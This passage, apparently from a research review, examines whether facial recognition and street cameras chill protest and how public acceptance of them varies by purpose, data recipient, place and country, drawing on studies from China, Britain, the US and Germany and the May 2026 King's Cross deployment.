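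A small number of arrests therefore does not prove that people feel free, since they may be too afraid to do anything that would get them arrested. But the simulation's results depend on its assumptions. Its authority faces no courts, elections or newspapers, and its individuals ignore one another. Real people are more willing and less afraid to march when they expect a crowd. Because the model leaves out this conformity, its estimates of how quickly a movement grows or collapses may be wrong.

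### Cameras and protests in China

*Limited Deterrence, Strong Preemption*, a 2026 conference paper, is the largest study of street cameras and protest. It mapped cameras in China by running software over 8.2 million street-view images from 577,637 locations. It then linked the map to 136,330 protests with known locations and to indicators of which cities had bought facial recognition.

| What they compared | What they found |
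|---|---|
| Areas within 200 meters, in the most heavily monitored places | Fewer protests |
| Areas 200 to 400 meters away | Signs that some protests had moved there |
| Areas farther away | No effect |
| Cities with denser and sparser cameras | No reliable difference in the number of protests |
| Cities with more and less facial recognition capacity | Fewer protests where capacity was greater, above all where cameras were also dense |

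The paper explains this pattern by two kinds of power. When people see a camera, they restrain themselves or move out of its view, which changes where they protest but not how many protests the city has. Facial recognition lets the authorities identify organizers and intervene before a protest grows. Facial recognition needs images, which would explain why it seems to matter most in cities with many cameras.

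A crowd that avoids cameras by moving a protest 300 meters, from the square in front of city hall to a side street, may lose its audience even though a city-level count would show no change.

The result for facial recognition is an association, and cities that buy the technology may also spend more on police or censor more heavily. Martin Beraja and colleagues studied Chinese procurement contracts in *AI-tocracy* (2023) and found that local unrest led governments to buy more facial recognition, and that the purchases reduced later unrest. If cities with more protests buy more of the technology, a simple comparison would tend to understate how much it suppresses protest. Heavier policing in those cities would bias the comparison toward overstating the effect. The two studies agree on the direction of the effect, which makes it more credible, but its size remains uncertain.

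The lack of an effect from camera density is also uncertain, because cameras are hard to detect in street-view images. Sheng and colleagues, who searched such images of large cities, found that a camera usually fills only 30 to 50 of the more than 400,000 pixels in an image. Software will miss many of them, and random errors like these usually make a real effect look smaller. The measure of facial recognition was based on purchases, which is also flawed because a purchase does not show how often the police used the system. Part of the contrast between cameras and facial recognition may therefore come from how well each was measured.

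Even if facial recognition does reduce protests in China, much of the reduction may not be a chilling effect, in which people censor themselves. When police prevent a demonstration by visiting its organizer the night before, the people who would have joined her never get to decide whether to protest.

The Population Studies and Training Center's *Preventing Collective Action Through Digital Surveillance* (2026) describes Han Zhang's argument that information from digital surveillance does not stop protests on its own. Authoritarian governments have relied on local police and neighborhood workers to act on it, and have had trouble checking whether these agents patrolled and reported. Zhang calls his account a "two-layer panopticon", extending Bentham's image of a prison where inmates are watched to one where the guards are watched too.

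Just Tech's *Under Watchful Eyes* reports that such agents in China lose one point for failing to keep records of their patrols and two to five for failing to settle complaints and prevent collective action. Cameras and agents were both associated with fewer protests, but complaints were less likely to turn into unrest only where there were more agents. Agents can promise to look into a family's grievance as well as threaten the family. Dictators face a similar choice, according to Xu (2020). They do not know precisely how each citizen feels about them, so they struggle to decide whom to repress and whom to win over, and digital surveillance affects that decision. Protests may therefore be rarer in heavily watched cities partly because of concessions, not only fear.

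### What activists report

Murray and colleagues interviewed 44 people, 32 in Uganda and 12 in Zimbabwe, who had experienced government surveillance or strongly suspected it. They were opposition politicians, human rights defenders, civil society leaders and journalists. Most reported censoring themselves. Interviewees also described people avoiding anyone they thought the state was watching, and a loss of trust that made it harder for groups to organize. The accounts from the two countries were very similar.

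These interviews are good evidence that surveillance can damage a political movement as well as frighten its members. They do not show what share of the public it affects, because the researchers chose people whom the state had reason to watch. The sample may understate the harm, though, because people who had already given up politics were less likely to be in it. The interviews also do not isolate the effect of cameras. Most interviewees had faced a mixture of physical and digital surveillance, and the researchers thought it would be artificial to separate the two.

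British activists describe similar damage, although protest is legal in Britain. Hadjimatheou combined two interviews of her own with testimony from earlier research. Officers photographed activists at close range, followed them between events, and called out to them by name from vans. One man lost touch with an acquaintance who had seen police surround him and feared becoming a target herself. Because police would stop and search anyone who spoke to them, some activists kept away from newcomers at demonstrations. A man whom police had followed for four days dreamed about them.

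Officers who wanted the activists to notice them caused most of this. A facial recognition van is less personal because it scans everyone and singles out almost nobody, so commuters who pass it are unlikely to react as the activists did. However, the software could make the older tactic much easier. Officers once had to learn an activist's face before they could call out her name, but a phone alert could give them the name of someone they had never seen.

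Watched people may also change how they protest without staying away. Storbeck, Jacobs and colleagues (2025), in *How do the increasing use of digital and AI-technology impact protests?*, observed demonstrations by the climate group Extinction Rebellion in The Hague and interviewed activists, police officers, journalists, campaign groups and the ombudsman. They found that surveillance technology could make both activists and police either extremely open about what they were doing or extremely cautious. One side's caution could also increase the other's. An officer who wears a balaclava to protect his privacy looks more threatening to protesters, who may then become more guarded too.

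Storbeck and colleagues call both caution and openness chilling effects. Caution fits the term well, but openness fits only if people feel forced into it. If both greater secrecy and greater openness count as chilling, almost any reaction to a camera will confirm the theory. Their study is more useful as evidence that police and protesters can come to distrust each other, which could make a demonstration more tense even if no one stays away.

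### Evidence from the internet

Some of the clearest measurements come from the web, where servers record people's behavior directly. Daymude and colleagues summarize a 2016 study by Penney of visits to Wikipedia before and after June 2013, when the public learned of mass online surveillance by the US National Security Agency. Visits to articles on privacy-sensitive topics fell immediately and significantly. In a survey published the following year, Penney found that personal legal threats and the certainty of government surveillance led to more self-censorship than laws that only set out what was forbidden.

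This is only indirect evidence about streets. Someone who decides not to open an article gives up very little, and nobody notices. A marcher has already chosen to be seen and may have friends who expect her to come, so she might be harder to deter. But a face identified at a protest can reveal her politics more plainly than a web page she once read, so she has more at stake. Murray and colleagues add that such studies show a drop in certain searches but not how that drop affects political life.

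Another online study that Daymude and colleagues cite followed Hong Kong's Twitter users after the national security law. Users deleted or restricted their accounts, removed old posts and moved away from sensitive subjects. The main change was the law, which reduced what the authorities would tolerate and raised the penalties. Tweets that had always been public became more dangerous to have written. Footage of a legal march could become dangerous in the same way if a later government changed the law.

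### King's Cross, May 16, 2026

London's police were wary of the chilling effect until recently. In September 2025 Rowley, the Met's commissioner, said the force had not used live facial recognition at any protest (Jaffer, *Met Police boss explains decision to not use facial recognition*). He was answering accusations of a double standard, because officers had used it at the Notting Hill Carnival but not at a rally led by the far-right activist Tommy Robinson a few weeks later. *Met chief reveals why facial recognition was not used* reports that he was "cautious" about using it at protests because of free speech concerns.

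Eight months later, on May 16, 2026, the force used it on people arriving for Robinson's next march, Unite the Kingdom. A pro-Palestinian march in central London and the FA Cup Final at Wembley took place the same day. To justify the cameras, the police cited intelligence that some people who might attend Robinson's event posed a threat to public safety. They also pointed to his previous march, in September 2025, when protesters attacked officers and tried to reach their opponents. According to Sylhet Mirror's *Forty-three arrests after enormous £4.5m police operation keeps rival protests apart* (2026), the cameras were at Euston and King's Cross St Pancras stations, where Robinson's supporters were likely to arrive. The police kept the cameras away from both marches' routes, assembly points and rallies.

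The Metropolitan Police list a single session for that day, at King's Cross. It lasted 4 hours and 22 minutes and scanned about 13,111 faces, many of them presumably ordinary travelers'. It led to three alerts and three arrests. The force recorded no false alerts, but it also recorded no confirmed true alerts, probably by mistake. The arrest rate, about one for every 4,400 faces, was lower than on Croydon's high street and higher than at Oxford Circus, but three arrests are too few to show whether the crowd contained an unusual number of wanted people.

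The police had said their watchlist would be intelligence-led, according to Police Professional's *MPS to deploy facial recognition at protests for first time*. It contained 17,314 people, compared with 17,550 for an ordinary session in Croydon the day before. The force may have added some names because of the march, but the similar sizes suggest it mostly searched for the same people as on any other day. The cameras were also poorly suited to finding the more than 50 suspects from September whom detectives had still not identified. Watchlists consist mainly of custody photographs, and CCTV images are not accurate enough to use, as Reuters' *On London's streets, facial recognition tests the balance between security and liberty* (2026) explains.

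Big Brother Watch, a British civil liberties group, said biometric identity checks must not become a condition of free speech. In the group's *Facial recognition technology used at London protest for the first time* (2026), its legal officer Jasleen Chaggar warned that Britain risked becoming "a nation of suspects". The police replied by citing the cameras' locations and how quickly the system deleted the biometrics of people who were not on the watchlist.

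The location of the cameras only partly resolves the objection, because people coming to the march by train could pass them, and the police chose the place for that reason. The police also scanned people on their way to one march and not the other. That choice was reasonable if the intelligence was sound, but outsiders cannot check whether it was. Whatever its motive, a police force that scans only some political movements could deter one side of a debate more than the other.

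Attendance at Robinson's march fell to about 60,000, according to an early police estimate, from 150,000 in September. The cameras, which the police had announced three days before the march, may have kept some people away, but there are other possible causes. The government had barred several prominent foreign speakers, Elon Musk did not address the rally as he had in September, and the police had promised a "zero-tolerance approach" with armored vehicles, dogs and some 4,000 officers. People who disliked the earlier violence may also have stayed home. Turnout at a single march isn't enough to separate these causes, and nobody has published a survey of the people who stayed away.

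### Who is deterred, and from what

Deterring some people from attending would be welcome. If a man who attacked officers in September stayed away in May because he feared being recognized, the police protected other people's right to march safely. The two sides did not seriously clash on May 16, but thousands of officers and a wide buffer zone kept them apart. It is therefore hard to tell whether the cameras contributed to the calm, just as it is hard to tell whether they lowered turnout.

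Fear of protesters can also change lawful behavior. The Met reported that many Jewish Londoners avoided the city center, public transport or recognizably Jewish clothing on days of pro-Palestinian marches, and that Muslim Londoners avoided transport hubs when Robinson's supporters were traveling. This is testimony about people staying away, much like that of activists who feel watched by police, and anyone who accepts one kind should take the other seriously. Visible policing might let some people use the streets more freely even as it discourages others.

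Live facial recognition flags only people on the watchlist, however, so it is an imprecise way to deter violence. It will miss a man with no police record who arrives with a bag of bottles, but it will flag a woman wanted over a missed court date who may want only to hear the speeches. If she stays away, it would be odd to call that a chilling effect on protest, because she has reason to avoid the police everywhere. But if the police regularly wait at protests for people like her, attending political events becomes riskier for her than staying home, even though her offense had nothing to do with politics.

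The man with the bottles and the peaceful people standing next to him have more to fear from a later search of the footage. British police routinely film demonstrations and may search the footage with retrospective facial recognition, according to Statewatch's *England* (2026). Deleting the biometrics of passers-by within seconds, as at King's Cross, does not protect them from such a search. Zalnieriute argues that protest has long depended on anonymity, because people in a crowd could express a shared view without answering for it individually. Marchers can wear masks to try to stay anonymous, but on May 16 officers had the power to order people to remove face coverings.

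Being identified is far more dangerous in some countries than in others. Zalnieriute reports that police in India have used a database that included "habitual protesters" to pick out dissidents at a prime minister's rally. British police have also kept files on peaceful protesters. One elderly man discovered he was in a database of "domestic extremists" although the police had no grounds to suspect him of a crime. He could take them to court, and a 2019 judgment found that they had systematically recorded people merely for attending protests. A journalist in a state that jails its critics has much less hope of a legal remedy.

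Murray and colleagues expect surveillance to have similar effects everywhere, differing mainly in degree, because they think people's sense of being at odds with the state matters more than the country they live in. British and African testimony is similar enough to support their view on how surveillance divides groups. That similarity doesn't justify applying the Chinese estimates to London, because those estimates may largely reflect officials stopping organizers in advance, and British police cannot lawfully stop someone merely for planning a peaceful march. For democracies, the evidence supports only the narrower conclusion that conspicuous police attention has driven some activists and their friends apart. No study described here has measured how many people stay home because their faces might be scanned in passing.

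## Which uses do people expect and accept?

Researchers have to ask people what they think of a camera, because those who keep walking past it may not approve of it, and many do not know what it does. Their answers depend heavily on which use of the camera they are asked about.

To "expect" something can mean to predict it or to believe it ought to happen. A shopper may expect a camera above the checkout because most stores have one, and expect the store not to sell pictures of her because she thinks it shouldn't. She may resent a practice she predicted, or welcome one that surprised her. A good study therefore measures how surprising people find a practice separately from how comfortable they are with it.

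### Vignettes and questions on the spot

In a vignette study, people judge described scenarios whose details the researchers vary systematically. In *Understanding People's Concerns and Attitudes Toward Smart Cities*, Emami-Naeini and colleagues (2023) asked 348 Americans to imagine a streetlamp with sensors. Depending on the version, the sensors collected video of people, the number of people, the sound of gunshots or air quality. The data went to the police, the mayor's office, insurance companies or everybody, and the operator kept it for one day or forever. Each participant judged four of the 32 possible versions, which together covered every type of data and every recipient.

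This design lets researchers use hundreds of answers to estimate the separate effects of data type, recipient and storage time. For example, some people judged both video that the police keep forever and air-quality data that insurers delete after a day. People answering an ordinary poll question, such as whether they support smart cameras, have different cameras in mind.

Vignettes are limited because people answer from home about a street they are not on. Experience sampling reduces this problem by questioning people during daily life, in the places they are visiting. It costs more per answer, so samples tend to be smaller, and researchers cannot choose where participants go.

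### Ten days in Pittsburgh

*Did you know this camera tracks your mood?* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2021) combined the two methods. Between May and November 2019, 123 people in Pittsburgh, Pennsylvania, carried a phone app for ten days. When participants stopped at a supermarket or a gym, the app asked them to confirm where they were. It then told them that some places like this one had started to use cameras in a certain way, and tested whether they had read the details. They said how surprised and how comfortable they were, whether they would want to be notified, and whether they would allow the practice if they had the choice. In the evening they explained their answers in a longer survey.

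The participants judged 2,328 scenarios, about 19 each, and gave 87 percent of their answers within an hour. The scenarios covered 16 purposes, most taken from news reports about real systems. Each scenario was plausible for its place, but the researchers did not know whether the place used its cameras that way.

Participants said they were somewhat or very uncomfortable with 59 percent of the scenarios (1,369). Scenarios with ordinary surveillance cameras and no analytics surprised them least, and they would have allowed nearly 70 percent of these. They would have allowed barely 20 percent of the scenarios in which a system read employees' moods to predict their productivity.

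Zhang and colleagues used a statistical model to compare each purpose with ordinary cameras, allowing for differences between people and places. They reported the results as odds ratios. If p is the chance that someone refuses, the odds of refusal are p / (1 − p). Each odds ratio is the odds of refusal for one purpose divided by the odds for ordinary cameras.

| Purpose | Identifies people? | Odds ratio for refusal |
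|---|---|---|
| Predicting health from restaurant visits | Yes | 29 |
| Predicting employees' productivity | Yes | 23.5 |
| Advertising based on reactions to goods | Yes | 16 |
| Advertising based on race or ethnicity | No | 16 |
| Tracking attendance | Yes | 13 |
| Selling offers to skip a line | Yes | 8.3 |
| Advertising based on reactions to goods | No | 7.6 |
| Rating service by customers' emotions | No | 6.9 |
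| Detecting illness at medical facilities | Yes | 6.8 |
| Advertising based on customer profiles | Yes | 6.5 |
| Using a face instead of an ID card | Yes | 5.5 |
| Finding known shoplifters and criminals | Yes | 3.0 |
| Measuring visitors' engagement at entertainment venues | Yes | 2.6 (not significant) |
| Detecting petty crime | Not at first | 1.8 (not significant) |
| Counting people | No | 1.7 (not significant) |

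An odds ratio of 23.5 means that the odds of refusal were 23.5 times as high, not that people were 23.5 times as likely to refuse. Someone with a 30 percent chance of refusing an ordinary camera has odds of refusal of 0.3 / 0.7, or 0.43. Multiplying those odds by 23.5 gives about 10, which is a 91 percent chance of refusal, or roughly three times the original chance.

The estimates are also imprecise. Based on the standard errors, the true odds ratio could plausibly lie anywhere from about 7 to 82 for productivity and from about 9 to 92 for health. Employers' mood readers were clearly much less acceptable than ordinary cameras, but the exact figures and the order of the top two rows are unreliable. At the bottom of the table, counting people and detecting petty crime did not differ significantly from ordinary cameras, but the data are also consistent with odds of refusal about five times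 as high.

The purposes at the top combined several things that people might dislike. In the health scenario, a restaurant chain identified its customers, read their moods and recorded their orders. In some versions, it could also pass the results to health insurers, who might raise the customer's premium. The scenario's odds ratio therefore measures the reaction to all of these elements together. The description of ordinary cameras, by contrast, mentioned a benefit, their use "to deter crime". Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their wording may sometimes have influenced people's answers either way.

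The row about known criminals is the most relevant to police use. Adding facial recognition to find them roughly tripled the odds of refusal. The person with a 30 percent chance of refusing an ordinary camera would have a 56 percent chance of refusing this one. The scenario also covered shoplifters and "bad actors", and the place itself was the operator, so it resembles a store's watchlist more than a police van in Croydon.

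The sample was young and well educated. Nearly 55 percent of participants were between 25 and 34, only three were over 64, and 72 percent had at least a bachelor's degree. All lived in or near one mid-sized American city and used Android phones. Their answers can show that purpose matters a great deal to some people, but the 70 and 20 percent figures are not estimates for the United States. Facial recognition has also become much more common since 2019, so some practices that surprised people then might not now.

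### Anonymity did not rescue advertising

In Pittsburgh, whether the cameras identified people made no consistent difference to their acceptance of targeted advertising. For advertising based on people's reactions to goods, the odds ratio was 7.6 for the anonymous version and 16 for the version that identified them. For the other kind of targeted advertising, it was 16 for the anonymous version and 6.5 for the version that matched faces to customer profiles.

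A possible reason is that the anonymous software in the scenarios estimated customers' race and ethnicity and used them to choose which coupons to offer. Three of the ten participants interviewed called advertising based on such features a form of profiling. One said it would "divide us more". Unlike a customer profile, which at least reflects what a person has bought, the anonymous system relied on appearance.

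Removing names therefore addresses only the objection to being identified, not objections to being sorted by race or to having a store study one's face at all. This result comes from two pairs of scenarios in one small study, though, and people might have been more accepting of anonymous advertising based on the time of day or the length of the line.

### The same camera in another place

In Pittsburgh, the odds of refusal varied by place even after controlling for purpose. Compared with large public places such as stadiums, parking garages and city halls, the odds were about 3 times as high in restaurants and cafés, 3.9 times as high at gas stations and 5.5 times as high in libraries. At bus stops and train stations, they were only 0.23 times as high.

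These results fit contextual integrity, since people go to a library to read what they like and to a station to travel through a crowd. They are weaker evidence than the results for purpose, because the researchers compared 16 kinds of place with the baseline, and with that many comparisons about one would look significant by chance. The result for stations is the most credible of the four because other researchers found something similar. Van Heek and colleagues, as summarized by Emami-Naeini and colleagues, found that people welcomed surveillance more in places with higher crime rates, such as train stations, than in places that felt safe. *Which Factors Affect Acceptance of Public Space Surveillance?* (Bates, Bayerl and Akhgar, 2025), a review of 50 studies published since 2015, also lists location among the factors related to acceptance, along with the technology, its perceived effectiveness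 and trust.

### Drones and license-plate readers in Austin

The Pittsburgh scenarios mostly concerned businesses. In June and July 2025, researchers asked 1,060 residents of Austin, Texas, about their city government. Each scenario paired a city department with a purpose, and residents rated how acceptable the scenario was on a five-point scale.

For drone cameras, the fire department's use in emergencies scored highest, at 4.58, while routine monitoring by the police scored 3.44. For license-plate readers, the highest score was 4.51, for the Department of Public Safety responding to an Amber Alert, a public bulletin about an abducted child. The lowest was 3.44, for the transportation department issuing tickets. Even the least popular uses averaged above the middle of the scale, though a minority may still strongly object to them.

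The highest- and lowest-scoring uses differ in both department and purpose, so comparing them does not show which matters more. When the researchers separated the two statistically, purpose had the larger effect. This agrees with the Pittsburgh study and adds a distinction within public safety between responding to an emergency and watching in case something happens. Residents may accept a drone at a fire but not the same drone on patrol, so a system they first approved of can lose their approval through function creep.

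The scenarios explained only a small part of the differences in people's answers. The Austin models reached at most 0.056 on McFadden's R², a common measure of fit on which 0 means that a model does no better than one with no explanatory factors. Two residents could therefore read the same description and rate it very differently, for reasons that the models did not capture. The sample came from an online panel rather than a random draw. The timing may also have affected the answers about license-plate readers. In May 2025, *Audit of APD License Plate Reader Program Reveals Privacy Concerns* (Sanders, 2025) reported that the city council would soon decide whether to renew a one-year pilot that opponents had called "mass surveillance". Some residents had probably heard that argument recently.

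Support also depends on whether people expect a benefit. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of public attitudes, describes a 2019 survey in four countries. In all four, people who thought facial recognition improved security were more likely to accept it.

### Who receives the data

In the streetlamp survey, people were more concerned about insurance companies having the data than about the police having it, with an odds ratio of 2.33. At that ratio, if 30 percent of people were concerned about the police, about 50 percent would be concerned about insurers. Participants also saw much less benefit, for themselves or for society, in giving the data to insurers.

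People in Germany made a similar distinction. In *The city isn't uploading me to TikTok*, Todt, Kablo and colleagues asked 172 people in a laboratory in November 2024 open questions about why sensors in public places did or did not worry them. Participants tended to be comfortable with cities, the police and researchers receiving the data, and with its use for safety, transport and city services. They worried more about private companies, unknown third parties and advertising. Because participants answered in their own words, this pattern does not come from a list of options written by the researchers. However, the sample was even narrower than the Pittsburgh one, since the average age was 23 and 78 percent had a background in information technology.

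Zhang and colleagues found that sharing data with others made people less comfortable but had no significant effect on whether they would allow a practice. The second result is hard to interpret because the recipient changed with the scenario. Ordinary cameras were described as sharing footage with the police, while the health scenarios involved sharing predictions with insurers. If sharing with the police reassured some people and sharing with insurers alarmed others, the two reactions could have canceled out in the average.

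These vignettes also did not describe a police department that opens its records to thousands of others, as many users of license-plate readers do. Approval of the police as a recipient may not extend to that kind of sharing. A resident who accepts her own town's police having the data may feel differently about an officer in another state, and researchers could test this by adding out-of-state police to the list of recipients.

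### How long the operator keeps it

Storage time mattered least of the three details in the streetlamp survey. Keeping data forever rather than for a day multiplied the odds of concern by 1.39, which would raise the share of a group that was concerned from 50 percent to 58. In Pittsburgh, the storage times for footage and for analysis results had no significant effect on refusals, although the longest stated period was only 30 days.

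Participants' explanations suggest that this small average combines two opposing views. Some thought permanent storage of video invaded their privacy. Others thought deleting it after a day was a waste, because people record video to look back at it when something has happened. Many said the operator should keep data for as long as the purpose required, which is unlikely to be either one day or forever.

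People give little weight to storage time, but according to the aggregation argument, long storage is one of the main dangers of public cameras. Vignettes are poorly suited to revealing that danger because each describes a single camera in a single place, which doesn't prompt people to consider what an operator could learn by combining a year of records from a whole city. Describing a searchable history of someone's movements might have a much larger effect on people's answers than the phrase "kept forever".

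### Approval in general and on one's own street

A survey about a technology in general may not predict how residents will react when a city installs it nearby. *Balancing privacy and trust* (Guazzo, Rosati and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,920 US residents about cameras that analyze traffic, measuring acceptance separately for cities in general and for the respondent's own area.

People who trusted the government to run the cameras were more accepting of them in general, but not locally. Privacy concerns reduced both kinds of acceptance. DCU TrustLAB's *Balancing Privacy and Trust*, a summary by two of the study's authors, reports that the reduction was much stronger locally. Trust depended mainly on whether people thought the government had good motives and whether they thought surveillance was necessary. It fell when they found the cameras intrusive.

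The summary gives two possible reasons for the local pattern. Traffic cameras are unobtrusive, so residents may never see a benefit from them, and cities often install them with little consultation. Both reasons are plausible, but the survey did not test them. It also measured every attitude at one time, so it cannot show which came first. People may credit the government with good motives because they already like the cameras, so a city would not necessarily gain support by explaining its motives better.

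A Florida survey gives some reason to doubt that people generally resist cameras close to home. For *Community Attitudes Toward the Use of Technology in Law Enforcement*, Stults, Brancale and colleagues (2025) mailed invitations to 15,000 random addresses in Leon County, which includes the state capital, and received 1,915 responses. Sixty percent of respondents said they would feel safer with a CCTV camera in their neighborhood, and the same share wanted more of them across the city and county. Only 42 percent wanted more license-plate readers. Perhaps people think a crime camera might help their own street, whereas a traffic camera mostly helps drivers passing through. The two surveys asked different questions, though, and only about 13 percent of the invited households in Leon County replied.

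### Patterns across the studies

The table shows which findings appear in more than one study and which depend on a single one.

| Detail | Pattern | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Safety is more acceptable than advertising | Recurs: Zhang and colleagues, Todt and colleagues |
| Purpose | Judging workers and predicting health are among the least acceptable uses | One study: Zhang and colleagues |
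| Purpose | Emergencies are more acceptable than routine monitoring | One study: the Austin survey |
| Recipient | Police and cities worry people less than insurers or private firms | Recurs: Emami-Naeini and colleagues, Todt and colleagues |
| Identification | Data that seems anonymous worries people less than video | Recurs: Emami-Naeini and colleagues, Todt and colleagues |
| Identification | Anonymity does not make targeted advertising acceptable | One study: Zhang and colleagues |
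| Retention | Storage time has little or no effect | Recurs: Emami-Naeini and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues |
| Place | Stations are among the most acceptable places | Recurs: Zhang and colleagues, Van Heek and colleagues |
| Place | Restaurants, libraries and gas stations are less acceptable | One study: Zhang and colleagues |
| Trust | Trust raises general acceptance but not local acceptance | One study: Guazzo and colleagues |

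*Regulating AI-Based Remote Biometric Identification* (Kieslich and Lünich, 2024) seems to contradict the idea that purpose matters. The researchers surveyed 983 German citizens about police systems that identify people from video. They varied whether the police used the system to prosecute criminals or to protect public events, and whether it worked live or afterwards. They asked whether people wanted a ban, independent audits or a public register of such systems. Neither the purpose nor the timing made a difference to the answers.

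The contradiction is smaller than it looks because Kieslich and Lünich compared two forms of policing, which differ less than catching thieves and selling coupons. They also measured demand for regulation, which can be high even for a system that people accept. In Pittsburgh, participants would have allowed nearly 70 percent of ordinary cameras, yet they wanted to be told about 60 percent of them at least once. Still, the German result suggests that the difference between live and retrospective facial recognition, which matters a good deal to lawyers, may matter less to the public. This needs confirmation because the sample consisted of volunteers from a research panel.

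All of these studies recorded what people said, which may differ from how they would act, since someone who rejects a camera in a survey does not have to find another supermarket. The same caution applies to *AI Eyes on the Road* (2025), in which 720 people judged pictures and descriptions of traffic cameras. They preferred conventional cameras to AI-enhanced ones and liked AI-enhanced cameras least when these also shamed offenders in public, but the survey did not test how they would react if a camera actually caught them speeding.

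### Learning about the cameras

Many people judge surveillance without knowing what is already in use. Police in Leon County used both license-plate readers and facial recognition, but for each technology, more than 80 percent of respondents were unsure or wrong about whether the police used it. UT Austin reported that focus groups held in Austin before the 2025 survey found a sizable gap between what residents knew and what the city collected. A lack of protest in such places is therefore poor evidence that residents consent to the surveillance.

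People also misjudge what sensors can do. In the German laboratory study, 78.5 percent of participants were at least slightly concerned about a video camera in a public place, compared with 42.5 percent for lidar, which measures distances with laser light, and 37.8 percent for radar. Those who were unconcerned often said that lidar and radar could not identify anyone, but researchers have identified people with both, and with thermal cameras, for example by the way they walk. Hong Kong's choice of laser and heat sensors for its lampposts would probably have reassured these participants. The sensors did not take ordinary pictures of faces, but they may still have allowed identification, depending on how much detail they recorded.

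Survey results conflict on whether people become more accepting as they learn more. In Austin, familiarity with drones was one of the strongest predictors of acceptance. But people who like drones may read more about them, so this does not show that learning about drones changed anyone's mind. Studies that question the same people repeatedly are better evidence, and in these people tend to become less accepting. Over the ten days in Pittsburgh, participants became less surprised by the scenarios and more likely to refuse them. In Germany, participants rated their concern about video cameras from 1 to 5 before and after walking past a set of sensors at a mock station turnstile. The average rose from 2.66 to 2.97 among those who only saw the sensors, and from 2.54 to 2.86 among those who also saw the images the sensors produced.

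Some of that increase may come from answering the same questions twice. The study had no comparison group that skipped the walk, and one participant said the repeated questions had caused concern. Participants' views also didn't all change in the same direction. One person in Pittsburgh began the study very uncomfortable with facial recognition and came to think it could be helpful if safeguards prevented abuse. Another stopped noticing it but still wanted privacy: "I've become desensitized to the practice." If a later survey found people less surprised by cameras, it could be measuring this kind of resignation, and it would need a separate question about comfort to distinguish that from approval.

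## How do views differ between countries and groups?

Most participants in those studies lived in the United States or Germany, and few samples were large enough to compare social groups. So officials in Beijing or Detroit can't assume that their residents think like young graduates in Pittsburgh. Comparisons between countries have found large differences in views on software that analyzes footage, but hardly any in views on ordinary cameras.

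### Traffic cameras in China, Europe and the United States

*AI Eyes on the Road* compares three regions. The researchers discarded responses that were unfinished, hurried or from other places, which left 601 of the original 720: 197 from China, 201 from Europe and 203 from the United States. Each person rated three systems. In the first, human operators watch the video and report accidents. In the second, AI identifies accidents, violations and details of the vehicles and pedestrians involved, and officers act on its findings. The third adds facial recognition and displays offenders' faces, names and ID details on a roadside screen, a practice used in China for jaywalkers.

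The researchers measured acceptance with four statements, such as "More systems like this should be used," on a scale from 1 to 7. The averages below are adjusted for age and gender.

| System | China | Europe | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cameras | 4.99 | 4.93 | 4.86 |
| AI cameras | 5.04 | 4.00 | 3.74 |
| AI cameras with public shaming | 4.77 | 3.01 | 3.18 |

People in all three regions accepted ordinary cameras about equally. The overall preference for ordinary cameras over AI cameras came entirely from Europeans and Americans, who rated AI cameras at or just below the middle of the scale. Chinese participants' ratings of the two did not differ significantly. They rated AI cameras with public shaming lower than AI cameras alone, but still higher than Europeans and Americans rated AI cameras alone.

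Europeans and Americans also thought AI cameras would do less for road safety than ordinary ones, even though the AI system has the same kind of cameras with analysis added. People who dislike a system may rate it lower on every question, so their doubts about its usefulness could be a result of their dislike as much as a reason for it.

The researchers recruited participants through online platforms and snowball sampling, in which participants pass a survey on to people they know, so 5.04 is not an estimate for China as a whole. They also assigned people to the country where they had lived longest in the past decade, so the Chinese group could include students living in Sweden or California. The questionnaire was available only in English and Chinese, which probably excluded many Europeans with less schooling, and the researchers did not record education. These problems alone are unlikely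 to explain a gap of more than a point, but they make its exact size uncertain.

The low scores for public shaming are also hard to interpret because that system identified people by their faces, disclosed their personal details and displayed them to passers-by, all at once. Europeans' acceptance dropped by a full point, but the humiliation may not have caused all or even most of the drop. Researchers could test this by also asking people about a camera that recognizes a jaywalker and sends her a private fine.

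### Four countries in 2019

The best-known earlier comparison, now mainly of historical interest, is *Between security and convenience* (Kostka, Steinacker and Meckel, 2021). It found that acceptance of facial recognition was highest in China and lowest in Germany, with Britain and the United States in between. Freie Universität Berlin's *The End of Anonymity?* reports acceptance of 67 percent in China, 47 percent in the United States and 38 percent in Germany.

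*Facial Recognition* (Steinacker, Meckel and colleagues, 2020) reports on a narrower question from the same research, which asked 6,633 people whether they accepted the technology's use "in public."

| | China | Germany | UK | US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept it in public | 50% | 37% | 39% | 35% |
| Oppose it in public | 22% | 39% | 33% | 38% |
| Think it increases security | 62% | 54% | 62% | 64% |
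| Think it increases privacy violations | 31% | 48% | 39% | 44% |
| Think it increases convenience | 65% | 22% | 20% | 30% |
| Trust government institutions "a lot" | 61% | 23% | 10% | 10% |

On the narrower question, acceptance was 12 points lower in the United States and 17 points lower in China, but hardly different in Germany. Americans therefore went from more accepting than Germans to slightly less accepting. A possible reason is that the broader question makes people think of uses like unlocking a phone, which many Americans may like more than street cameras. Any ranking of these three Western countries depends on the exact question asked.

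The survey reached people through more than 100 phone apps, which offered small rewards to users who did not know the topic in advance. This recruits a wider range of people than snowball sampling, but it leaves out anyone who is offline. The survey took place in August and September 2019, before Detroit police wrongfully arrested Robert Williams in 2020 because of a mistaken face match. *Exploring Public's Perception of Safety and Video Surveillance Technology* (Ardabili, Pazho and colleagues, 2023) reports that his arrest set off a wider debate about racial bias in the technology. Americans who answered the same questions today would have heard much more about its mistakes.

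National polls that don't come from companies selling the technology are more recent, but they are hard to compare because they ask different questions. In the New Zealand privacy commissioner's 2024 survey, 49 percent of people were concerned or very concerned about facial recognition in stores, according to DefSec's *In your face*. In the University of Lincoln's *Public Attitudes Towards the Use of Face Recognition Technology* (2022), 58 percent trusted the police to use it, 43 percent trusted the government and 18 percent trusted private companies. Americans also trusted the police more than companies in a 2019 poll that Steinacker and colleagues cite. More than half of respondents trusted the police to use facial recognition responsibly, compared with 36 percent for technology companies and 18 percent for advertisers.

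Trust in particular users of facial recognition differs between countries. Biometric Update's *Different responses worldwide to facial recognition in criminal justice, report suggests* describes a survey of more than 3,000 people in Britain, Australia and the United States. Americans were more accepting of governments and companies tracking people with facial recognition but trusted the police less to use it, a difference that a single figure for American acceptance would hide.

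### A system that could identify protesters

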